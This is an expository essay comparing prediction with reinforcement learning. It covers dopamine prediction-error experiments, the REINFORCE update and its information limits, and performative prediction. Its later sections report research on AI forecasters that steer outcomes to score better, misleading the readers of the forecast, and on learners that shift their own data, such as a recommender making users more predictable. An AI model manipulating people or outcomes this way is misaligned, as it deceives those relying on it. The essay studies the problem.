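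In the first test, mice with no previous experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops increased in every mouse. If dopamine encodes a reward prediction error, the response should have started high and decreased slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so slowly learning to like sugar doesn't explain the increase. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a sound and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly, though discounting should have reduced it. The researchers also suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. All of these mice learned the task, although standard TD learning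 predicted that they would not learn it at all.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every version of the TD account. The theory doesn't specify which internal states an animal's brain distinguishes, and different choices of states can produce different errors. They regarded this flexibility as a weakness because it makes the theory hard to refute. They claimed to have refuted only TD learning with the conventional assumptions about states.

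According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Qian and colleagues later tested the two accounts against each other by giving animals extra rewards, some announced by another cue and some unannounced. The unannounced rewards weakened the response to the original cue more. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence for forward prediction, presumably because the original cue precedes neither kind of extra reward, so a simple backward count would treat both kinds alike. *Memory erasure* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue. An announced reward would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. This reply is possible, but it defends the retrospective theory by adding an assumption about how animals represent events, which is what Jeong and colleagues had criticized in the TD account.

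The speed of learning poses a different challenge. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times further apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so an hour of training produces the same learning whether it contains many rewards or few. The TD update described above has a constant step size and doesn't produce this rule without some addition.

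Other experiments suggest that dopamine signals errors in predicting other events as well as reward. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats that were learning which events followed which (*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, 2020). The standard TD account predicts that a burst of dopamine adds value to the cues that came before it, but the cues gained no value in any of the three experiments. The rats instead learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewards. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

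So the simple form of the textbook claim that dopamine is the TD error is less secure than it was in 1997. The dispute is mostly about what brains predict and how they learn it. Even the backward-looking theory produces a forecast, and Jeong and colleagues said their framework includes prediction errors about how often events happen. TD learning works as a forecasting method whether or not any animal uses it.

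### Predicting one's own actions

Some dopamine neurons appear to respond to the difference between an action and a prediction, and not to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, an area at the back of a structure involved in choosing actions. The signal there followed movements towards the side of the body opposite the recording and hardly responded to reward.

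The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. It shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement became less predictable and the signal grew again. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

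To test whether this signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the same area while mice were making their choice. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. They did not favour it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine seems to have strengthened a habit rather than directly pushed the animal to that side. Stimulation at the moment of choice in the ventral striatum, where dopamine did follow reward, had no such effect.

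In the example with three replies, the label "B" raised the model's score for B by 0.7, which is the target probability of 1 minus the 0.3 the model had given it. An action prediction error has a similar form, but the label is whatever action the animal just took. A learner with only this signal therefore learns to repeat its own actions. In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, such a learner began by going left and right at random, learned to predict and repeat random choices, and never mastered the task. A learner with only a reward prediction error mastered it, and one with both signals learned faster. The reward signal established the right habit, and the action signal then reinforced it.

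The results in mice fit this division of labour. When the researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training, the animals learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower level of performance. Temporarily silencing neurons there had no significant effect early in training. Its effects began to increase consistently once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time, when they already had a preference worth repeating. The prediction error about actions involves real prediction, but reward made the predicted action a good one.

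### From a forecast to a choice

A perfect estimate of a state's value doesn't select an action. In the left-or-right state, the value under the learner's current policy is exactly 0.5, but that number doesn't show which direction leads to reward. TD learning predicts outcomes well even in the five-state random walk, which has no actions to choose from.

To choose an action, the learner needs a way to compare actions, such as a separate estimate for each, and a rule for using the comparison. Under one rule that Schultz and colleagues described, a rat in a maze takes actions that go with increases in dopamine and avoids those that go with decreases. A Q-learning agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Other methods change the policy directly and use value estimates only to judge how well an action turned out.

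The choice rule can determine how well a learner does even when its forecasts are good. Sutton and Barto tested Q-learning on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Q-learning learned the values of the best policy, which takes the shortest route, along the cliff's edge. But the learner took a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes walked off the cliff. Sarsa, a TD method whose target uses the action the learner actually takes next, learned values that accounted for those random actions. It took a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

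## The policy update: how it resembles label-matching and where it differs

A Q-learning agent chooses actions using value estimates. The methods developers use on language models mostly adjust the probabilities of replies directly. The simplest of these is REINFORCE, whose update resembles training on labels so closely that the same few lines of code can do both.

Suppose a new prompt has three possible replies. Reply A gets a reward of 1, B gets 0.8 and C gets 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters to raise the expected reward.

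### Deriving the update

Write π(a) for the probability of reply a and r(a) for its reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

and its gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

Computing this sum directly would require the reward of every reply. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and substituting this gives

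∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

where E is an average over replies sampled from the policy. The learner can therefore sample one reply, get its score and multiply the score by ∇log π(a), the direction that makes that reply more likely. Averaged over many samples, the result is the exact gradient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads the formula as a direction of change multiplied by how good the action was. Since the formula never differentiates the reward, the scorer can be a person, a robot's surroundings or a program that nobody can look inside.

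Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves ∇J unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.6 gives each reply's advantage, which is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.6 for C. Using advantages instead of rewards makes individual updates much less noisy. In the example, it reduces the variance of the updates to A's raw score by a factor of seven.

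### The same formula with different inputs

Training on labels moves the parameters along

∇log π(y), where y comes from the data

and REINFORCE moves them along

advantage × ∇log π(a), where a comes from the model.

For a model that turns raw scores into probabilities, *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) writes out the second rule. Start with 1 for the sampled reply and 0 for the others, subtract the policy's probabilities, and multiply by the advantage and the step size. With a step size of 1, the example gives these changes:

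| Event | A's raw score | B's raw score | C's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data supply the label "A" | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| The model samples A (advantage 0.4) | +0.32 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| The model samples B (advantage 0.2) | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| The model samples C (advantage −0.6) | +0.12 | +0.30 | −0.42 |
| Average over the model's samples | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.18 |

Sampling A has exactly 0.4 times the effect of the label "A". The resemblance extends to long replies, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. REINFORCE therefore adjusts every token much as next-token training would, but multiplies all the adjustments by one number. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) emphasises that this number scores the whole reply and not any particular token.

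Benhamou (2019) concluded that policy-gradient learning can be cast as supervised learning with discounted rewards in place of the true labels. This is a fair description of the computation, but in the formula the sampled reply takes the label's place, and the reward is only a multiplier. The model produced that reply itself, nobody has endorsed it as correct, and it may be the worst one available.

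### Where each kind of training stops

On average, the first update in the example raises B's raw score the most, although A is the better reply. B gains more because the model samples it more often, and the average change to a reply's raw score is its probability times its advantage. If the learner keeps taking average steps of size 1, B's probability climbs to about 0.63 after seven steps. By then the expected reward is close to B's reward of 0.8, so B is hardly better than average. B soon becomes worse than average, and its probability starts to fall. A's probability overtakes B's on the 19th step and then approaches 1.

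A model could instead start from the same probabilities and train with log-loss on data in which A is the right label 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The average change to each raw score is the label's frequency minus the model's probability, which is initially 0.4 for A and −0.2 for each of the others. These changes shrink to zero as the model's probabilities approach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where they stay. Although A is the most common label, raising its probability further would increase the loss. The average loss is about 0.90 at the matching probabilities, but would rise to about 1.21 at 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, because the loss would be much larger whenever the right label was B or C.

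Log-loss behaves this way because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. It therefore encourages calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains about 60% of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

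Expected reward has no such stopping point because it is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds 0.002 to the expected reward whether A has 20% or 98%. With log-loss, the benefit of raising a label's probability is proportional to the label's frequency divided by its current probability, so it falls as the probability rises. When the model matches the data, this ratio is 1 for every label, and moving probability between labels no longer reduces the loss.

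*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, shows how close the two objectives are mathematically. It turns the rewards into a target distribution by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which gives about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17 in the example. Log-loss would average the logarithm of the policy's probabilities over samples from this target. Expected reward, apart from a constant, averages the logarithm of the target's probabilities over samples from the policy. Because these samples come from the policy, it maximizes expected reward by sampling only where the target is highest, rather than by matching the target.

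Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this property makes RL-trained models tend to keep giving one answer when several are equally good. They trace this tendency to the probability that multiplies each reply's advantage. If A and B both earned 1, B would still gain more than A as the policy moved away from C, because B started with a higher probability. Once C was gone, every split between A and B would earn the same reward, so nothing would correct the imbalance.

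The paper overstates one point. It says that the initial values of probability times advantage determine which outcome wins. In the example those values are 0.08 for A and 0.10 for B, yet A wins, because advantages change as the policy improves. Its remedy is instructive, though. Dividing each reward by the current probability of the reply removes the multiplier, and the average change to a raw score becomes

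r(a) − π(a) × (sum of all rewards)

This is the log-loss update, scaled up, for a target proportional to the rewards. Training would end with probabilities of about 0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version found all four. A designer can therefore make rewards behave like labels, but only by giving up on maximising reward.

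### Rewarding correct guesses

The difference may come from the example's scores, which had little to do with prediction. Suppose instead that the model is rewarded for correct predictions. The environment draws label A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The model samples a guess and earns 1 if it matches the label.

A model that guesses in proportion to the true frequencies gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a model that always guesses A gets 0.6. The expected reward is again linear in the model's probabilities, so training pushes the model to always guess the most common label. The model loses its estimate of how likely each label is, even though RL rewards it for correct predictions.

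Therefore, if the reward depends on whether a sampled token was right, one-token RL of the kind Patel described trains a different model than next-token prediction does.

When each input has just one right label, RL and supervised learning have the same best policy, but they can produce different networks. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers both ways, with RL giving a reward of 1 for sampling the correct class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, RL lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2–3%. When an attacker used a network's gradients to alter the pictures misleadingly, however, accuracy was 56% for an RL-trained network and 5% for its supervised counterpart. Zou and colleagues found that RL left the network with smaller and less stable gradients for an attacker to follow. But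 misleading pictures designed using a supervised network still fooled the RL-trained one.

### Does a policy predict itself?

A defender of the prediction view could answer that the policy is a forecast of the system's own actions. If the policy gives action A a probability of 0.2, the system produces A in about 20% of its samples.

Every policy is perfectly calibrated about its own sampling at every stage of training, even before it has learned anything. If the model trained with log-loss on its own unselected replies, the average update would therefore be zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the average update. The systematic part of REINFORCE's update comes entirely from the advantages. Without them, individual updates would still move the model at random, because each would make the reply it happened to give a little more likely. Greenstreet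 and colleagues simulated a learner with only an action prediction error, and it got stuck in this way.

Making a policy more certain of its own replies doesn't necessarily increase its reward. A policy that always gives A predicts itself perfectly, but so does one that always gives B or one that always gives C, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. From the starting probabilities in the example, the quickest way to make the policy more predictable is to raise the probability of B and lower that of A, because B is already the most common reply.

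REINFORCE doesn't train the policy to forecast which reply is best, although such a forecast would at least be right or wrong about something outside the model. Suppose the evidence available to the model leaves a 60% chance that A is the correct answer, a 30% chance that B is and a 10% chance that C is. A good forecaster would report those probabilities. A policy that earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer does best by always answering A, even though A has a 40% chance of being wrong. The policy's probability of 1 for A is therefore a decision about what to say and doesn't measure its confidence that A is correct.

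### Pushing away from a bad reply

The advantage of C is −0.6, so when the model samples C, the update makes C less likely. An ordinary label makes other replies less likely only as a side effect of making the labeled reply, such as A, more likely.

A negative advantage gives no information about which other replies should gain the lost probability. In the example, sampling C raises B's score by 0.30 and A's by 0.12, in proportion to the probabilities they already had, even though A is the better reply and the feedback on C doesn't show that B is good. Most of B's average gain of 0.10 comes from samples of C, which contribute 0.09. Samples of B add 0.05, and samples of A subtract 0.04.

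An invented label could have the same effect. If the target gave C a probability of 0 and split the rest between A and B in their current ratio of 2 to 5, log-loss would move the raw scores in the same direction as the negative advantage does. But that target is the model's own probabilities with C removed and the other two scaled up to sum to 1. It changes whenever the model changes, and it adds no information about A and B.

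Negative updates also have no natural end. Another label in favour of a reply that already has a probability of 0.99 raises its raw score by only 0.01, and the loss can never fall below zero. But an advantage of −0.6 on a reply with a probability of 0.01 still lowers its raw score by about 0.59, and its log-probability can keep falling without limit. This does little harm if the samples are fresh, since the model then produces the reply only once in a hundred tries, but it can do a lot of harm if the learner keeps reusing old samples of a reply it has already learned to avoid. According to the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), RL on language models is very sensitive to stale samples. The post attributes this to bias in general, but repeated negative updates are plausibly part of the cause.

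The same post says that RL works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful replies because fine-tuning has to predict every token, including the irrelevant ones, while RL uses only the outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because REINFORCE also adjusts the probability of every token. With pass/fail rewards and fresh samples from a single prompt, the average REINFORCE update even points in the same direction as the log-loss update on the successful replies. The difference in performance probably arises outside that simple case. Subtracting the average reward reduces noise, RL weights easy and hard prompts differently, and a model that makes several passes over one fixed set of successes will start to learn their accidental details.

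### Replies the model hardly ever gives

The learner gets no reward for a reply it never samples. Suppose A had started with a probability of 0.001 and B with almost all the rest. The learner would have a 61% chance of drawing 500 samples without seeing A, and during that time it would have no evidence of a better reply than B. A single label for A would raise A's raw score by 0.999, compared with about 0.0002 for the average REINFORCE update.

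The same weighting applies between prompts. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that, when each prompt has one correct answer, the average policy gradient equals the log-loss gradient multiplied by the probability of that answer, which is the pass rate. On an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, log-loss raises the raw score of the correct answer by 0.1, and REINFORCE raises it by 0.09 on average. On a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the increases are 0.99 and 0.0099. REINFORCE's average increase is therefore about nine times larger on the easy prompt than on the hard one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this imbalance by dividing the summed update by the number of successful samples instead of the total number of samples. As the number of samples grows, the objective approaches a log-likelihood.

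Such corrections help only if some sample succeeds. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they have already learned from text that covers a vast range of behaviour, so they have a fair chance of producing a reasonable answer. *How Can LLM RL Work* says that for tasks ordinary text covers badly, developers first train the model on examples that resemble the behaviour they want, until some of its attempts pass. The paper describes exploration in general as far from solved.

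### How much one reward can teach

Information theory puts a number on the difference between a label and a score. Learning that something happened gives −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability it had beforehand, so a rare event is more informative than a common one. A label that reveals the right answer gives −log₂ p bits when the model's pass rate is p. A pass/fail reward gives, on average,

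H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) sets out. It is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5, where it equals 1 bit.

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.125 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

At a pass rate of 0.01, a pass provides the full 6.64 bits of information, because it reveals the right answer just as a label would. But only one attempt in a hundred passes on average, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits.

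*bits per sample*, an essay on Patel's website, uses the words "The sky is" to illustrate the problem. A label gives an untrained model the next word, "blue". With rewards alone, the model would learn only that guesses such as "halcyon" and "serendipity" are wrong, and might need around 100,000 guesses to find "blue". If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling trends suggest, then most of the work lies at pass rates where a reward gives the model almost no information. The essay argues that the advantage the table seems to show for rewards at pass rates above 0.5 therefore applies to little of the training.

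A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports that 60 small training runs agreed with the theory. The task was to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The theory predicts that a learner shown the answer needs the same number of episodes whatever N is, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to N. If the feedback were "too high" or "too low" instead, a learner could halve the range each time and find a number between 1 and 1,000 in about ten guesses. Both kinds of feedback can carry at most 1 bit per guess, but "right" or "wrong" carries far less than that until the guesses are good.

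*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025 with John Schulman as lead author, made the argument precise for policy gradients. Each update is ∇log π(a) multiplied by the advantage. Computing ∇log π(a) doesn't require the reward, so all of the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take 16 distinguishable values, an episode can provide at most 4 bits, regardless of the reply's length or the model's size. By comparison, text provides roughly 1 bit per token, and a reply may contain thousands of tokens.

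If RL delivers so little information, a few adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, that gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and training it with RL worked as well as training the full model. In supervised training, small LoRAs did worse than the full model once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

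Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). RL raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

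Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording and gives the model no way to separate them, whereas over many samples only the useful features correlate with high rewards. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the worked solutions came from outside the model, while the model generated the RL samples itself. Qwen's earlier training may also have included similar problems, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for its GSM8K experiments. Either way, 26 bytes are too few to store the arithmetic these problems require, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already, and RL made the model use it.

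This partly explains why RL succeeds with so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work* observes that a language model can improve noticeably within ten RL steps, and argues that the few bits it receives concern exactly the task the developer cares about. Most of the information in text concerns other things. In an example from *bits per sample*, learning which word follows "Bob's favorite color is" doesn't make the model better at mathematics. A few relevant bits can redirect a model that is already capable, but they are too few to teach it English.

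Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, not to RL in general. A learner that also predicts what it will observe can check its predictions at every step, whatever the final score. *bits per sample* makes the same point with the example of an entrepreneur whose company has just failed, where very little of what she has learned comes from the fact that it failed.

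## Predictions that change what they predict

An RL learner's actions affect which scores it receives and which situations come next, whereas the labels in supervised learning stay the same whatever the model predicts. Some forecasts fall between the two because people act on them. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, so the road becomes busier than predicted.

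*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought such forecasts into the theory of machine learning. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. This distribution is the same for every θ in supervised learning but varies with θ in performative prediction, though the model still has a prediction loss such as squared error.

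According to a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because the economy would react to any forecast with enough authority. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one possible forecast will still come true after it is published, provided the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps.

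### Forecasting a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability θ that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to it, so the actual probability is

g(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ

The newspaper does this for many similar banks and updates its forecast to match what happened. It starts with a forecast of 0 and sees runs at 20% of the banks, so it publishes 0.2. That forecast raises the share to 32%, so it publishes 0.32, then 0.392, then about 0.435. Each update closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. At 0.5 the forecast matches the outcomes it brings about, so further updates no longer change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

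A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest expected loss after accounting for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. The expected squared error is the sum of (θ − g)², the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, and g(1 − g), the variance of the outcome, which remains even when the forecast matches that probability.

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Error from the wrong probability | Error from randomness | Total |
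|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0.5. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces therefore has the highest expected error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both off by 20 percentage points, but they make the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the 20-point gap adds.

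This problem isn't specific to squared error. Log-loss penalizes a confident mistake without limit, so it rules out forecasts of 0 and 1, but the forecasts that score best are still about 0.17 and 0.83. When the forecast is 0.17, the actual probability of a run is 0.30.

### When retraining converges

Retraining settled down in this example because depositors reacted only moderately. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version that depends on three numbers:

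- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss has as the parameters vary.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the bank run, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the factor is 0.6, as in the newspaper's forecasts.

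Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. Suppose the authorities always prevent a run when the forecast is at least 0.5, and a run always happens when it is lower. After a forecast of 1 there are no runs, so the newspaper switches to 0. Runs then happen everywhere, so it switches back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Neural networks generally do not meet the curvature condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the theory with data that depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

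Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss has high curvature. That guarantee is weak here, because it allows the two forecasts to differ by up to 0.6, and they actually differ by 0.5.

Forecasts can be accurate even if people's reactions to them jump suddenly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, however outcomes respond, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. But he also constructs a case in which calibration is worthless. The actual probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones, so no single forecast matches the actual probability. A forecaster that picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on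 average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would give an error of 0.01.

A forecast can also look right because the people who supplied the data reacted to it, while everyone else reacts differently. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this problem using the example of an app that learns from existing users and has to predict new ones. In their worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on how wrong a model can be in that case, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Retraining on the distorted data can still improve those guarantees.

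### A control problem with a prediction loss

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the loss of a new model into two parts. Learning is doing well on the data as they are now, and steering is moving the data to where the loss is lower. Suppose the newspaper switches its prediction from 0.5 to 0. If depositors didn't react, half the banks would still have runs, and the expected error would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. Their reaction then lowers it by 0.30, to 0.20. The switch is much worse as learning, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

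Finding the best forecast is therefore the kind of control problem RL addresses. The forecast is the action, the depositors are the environment, and the reward is minus the squared error. What depositors do after one forecast doesn't show how they would react to another, so the newspaper has to try other forecasts or already know how depositors respond.

Optimizing for accuracy also does not favor the bank's survival. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, although 0 leads to runs at 20% of banks and 1 leads to runs at 80%. If depositors became slightly more nervous, raising the underlying risk by one percentage point so that g(θ) = 0.21 + 0.6θ, a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of 0.21 and a forecast of 1 an expected error of 0.19. An optimal forecaster that had been calming depositors by predicting 0 would then switch to predicting 1, which would cause runs at 81% of banks.

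A learner ends up at 0.5 or at one of the extremes depending on how its update treats the outcome. If the outcome has probability q and the forecast is θ, the expected squared error is q(1 − 2θ) + θ². Suppose the current forecast is θ = 0.6, which makes the actual probability q = 0.56.

1. The ordinary update treats q as fixed at 0.56. The slope is 2(θ − q) = 0.08, so training lowers the forecast, towards 0.5.
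2. An update that includes the forecast's influence adds the effect of θ on q, which is 0.6, times the effect of q on the error, which is 1 − 2θ = −0.2. This contributes −0.12, so the full slope is −0.04 and training raises the forecast, towards 1.

The two updates use the same loss and forecast but move in opposite directions. TD learning treats its own target as a fixed label, which is the same kind of omission the first update makes.

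REINFORCE accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome without anyone having to know g. Suppose the newspaper samples its forecast from 0, 0.5 and 1 with equal probability. The expected rewards are −0.20, −0.25 and −0.20, so 0.5 has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in general form in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under suitable conditions, gradient training on observed outcomes leads to forecasts that come true. A policy gradient on the same score, or Q-learning over possible forecasts, leads to performatively optimal ones.

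### Can a better score keep the forecaster honest?

Oesterheld and colleagues were interested in AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions and might seem safe for that reason. They asked whether proper scoring rules such as log-loss still reward honesty when the forecaster knows that its forecast can affect the outcome.

For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast would prove accurate but a different forecast scores better. When the world's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the figure is weak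 evidence of how large the problem would be in practice.

With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring report as close to honest as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts to the report. But the rule must penalize a mistake near one probability exponentially more than the same mistake near another, so a model trained this way might learn some probabilities well and others badly. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring report arbitrarily accurate.

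Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports may have several to choose from. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasting a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make a run exactly that likely. Retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from any forecast above 0.6 it leads to 0.9. The best-scoring report under squared error is instead to announce a run with certainty, which makes one about 95% likely.

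*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, for cases where a decision-maker asks what would follow from each available action and then chooses one. This competition removes the usual reason for steering, because an outcome that is easier to predict helps a forecaster's rivals as much as it helps the forecaster.

Researchers disagree about which kind of forecast is the better goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, say that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the loss with the model's influence included. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts, because only those give the reader the true probability. I think the second view is right for a published forecast, since a depositor who reads "0%" and faces a 20% risk has been misled. A bank deciding whom to lend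 to has a better case for counting the effects of its decisions, but it should then use a loss that measures those effects, because prediction error measures only how predictable borrowers have become.

### Learners that shift their own data

A prediction's influence often takes effect later, on data the learner hasn't seen yet. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would exploit such delayed effects when their designers meant them to consider only the present.

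In the supervised test, a model predicted two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became trivial to predict. In the RL test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperated averaged 0.5 more per step than one that never did (0 versus −0.5). The discount factor was 0, so the agent's objective excluded the later benefit.

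Ordinary gradient training and REINFORCE almost always ignored the delayed benefit, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many learners sacrificed present performance to improve their future data, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed. No individual learner's update credited the later benefit, but the copying selected for it by favouring learners that had already made their own task easier.

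Q-learning sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Most of its cooperation came in long stretches, when it was also receiving the reward for its previous choice, and it attributed that reward to the current choice. Delayed effects therefore entered the update despite the discount factor of 0.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. Rotation did not work well in a third experiment, a simulated news service where showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones. Population-based training made a click predictor more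 accurate sooner and changed the users faster. Among predictors with more than 60% accuracy, it also changed the users more for the same accuracy. The researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment shows what a training method can do with such users but doesn't measure what real platforms do.

A company could unintentionally recreate the copying step by releasing several versions of a click predictor and keeping whichever was most accurate after release. Even if each version learned from fixed labels, this selection would favour versions that had made their users more predictable.

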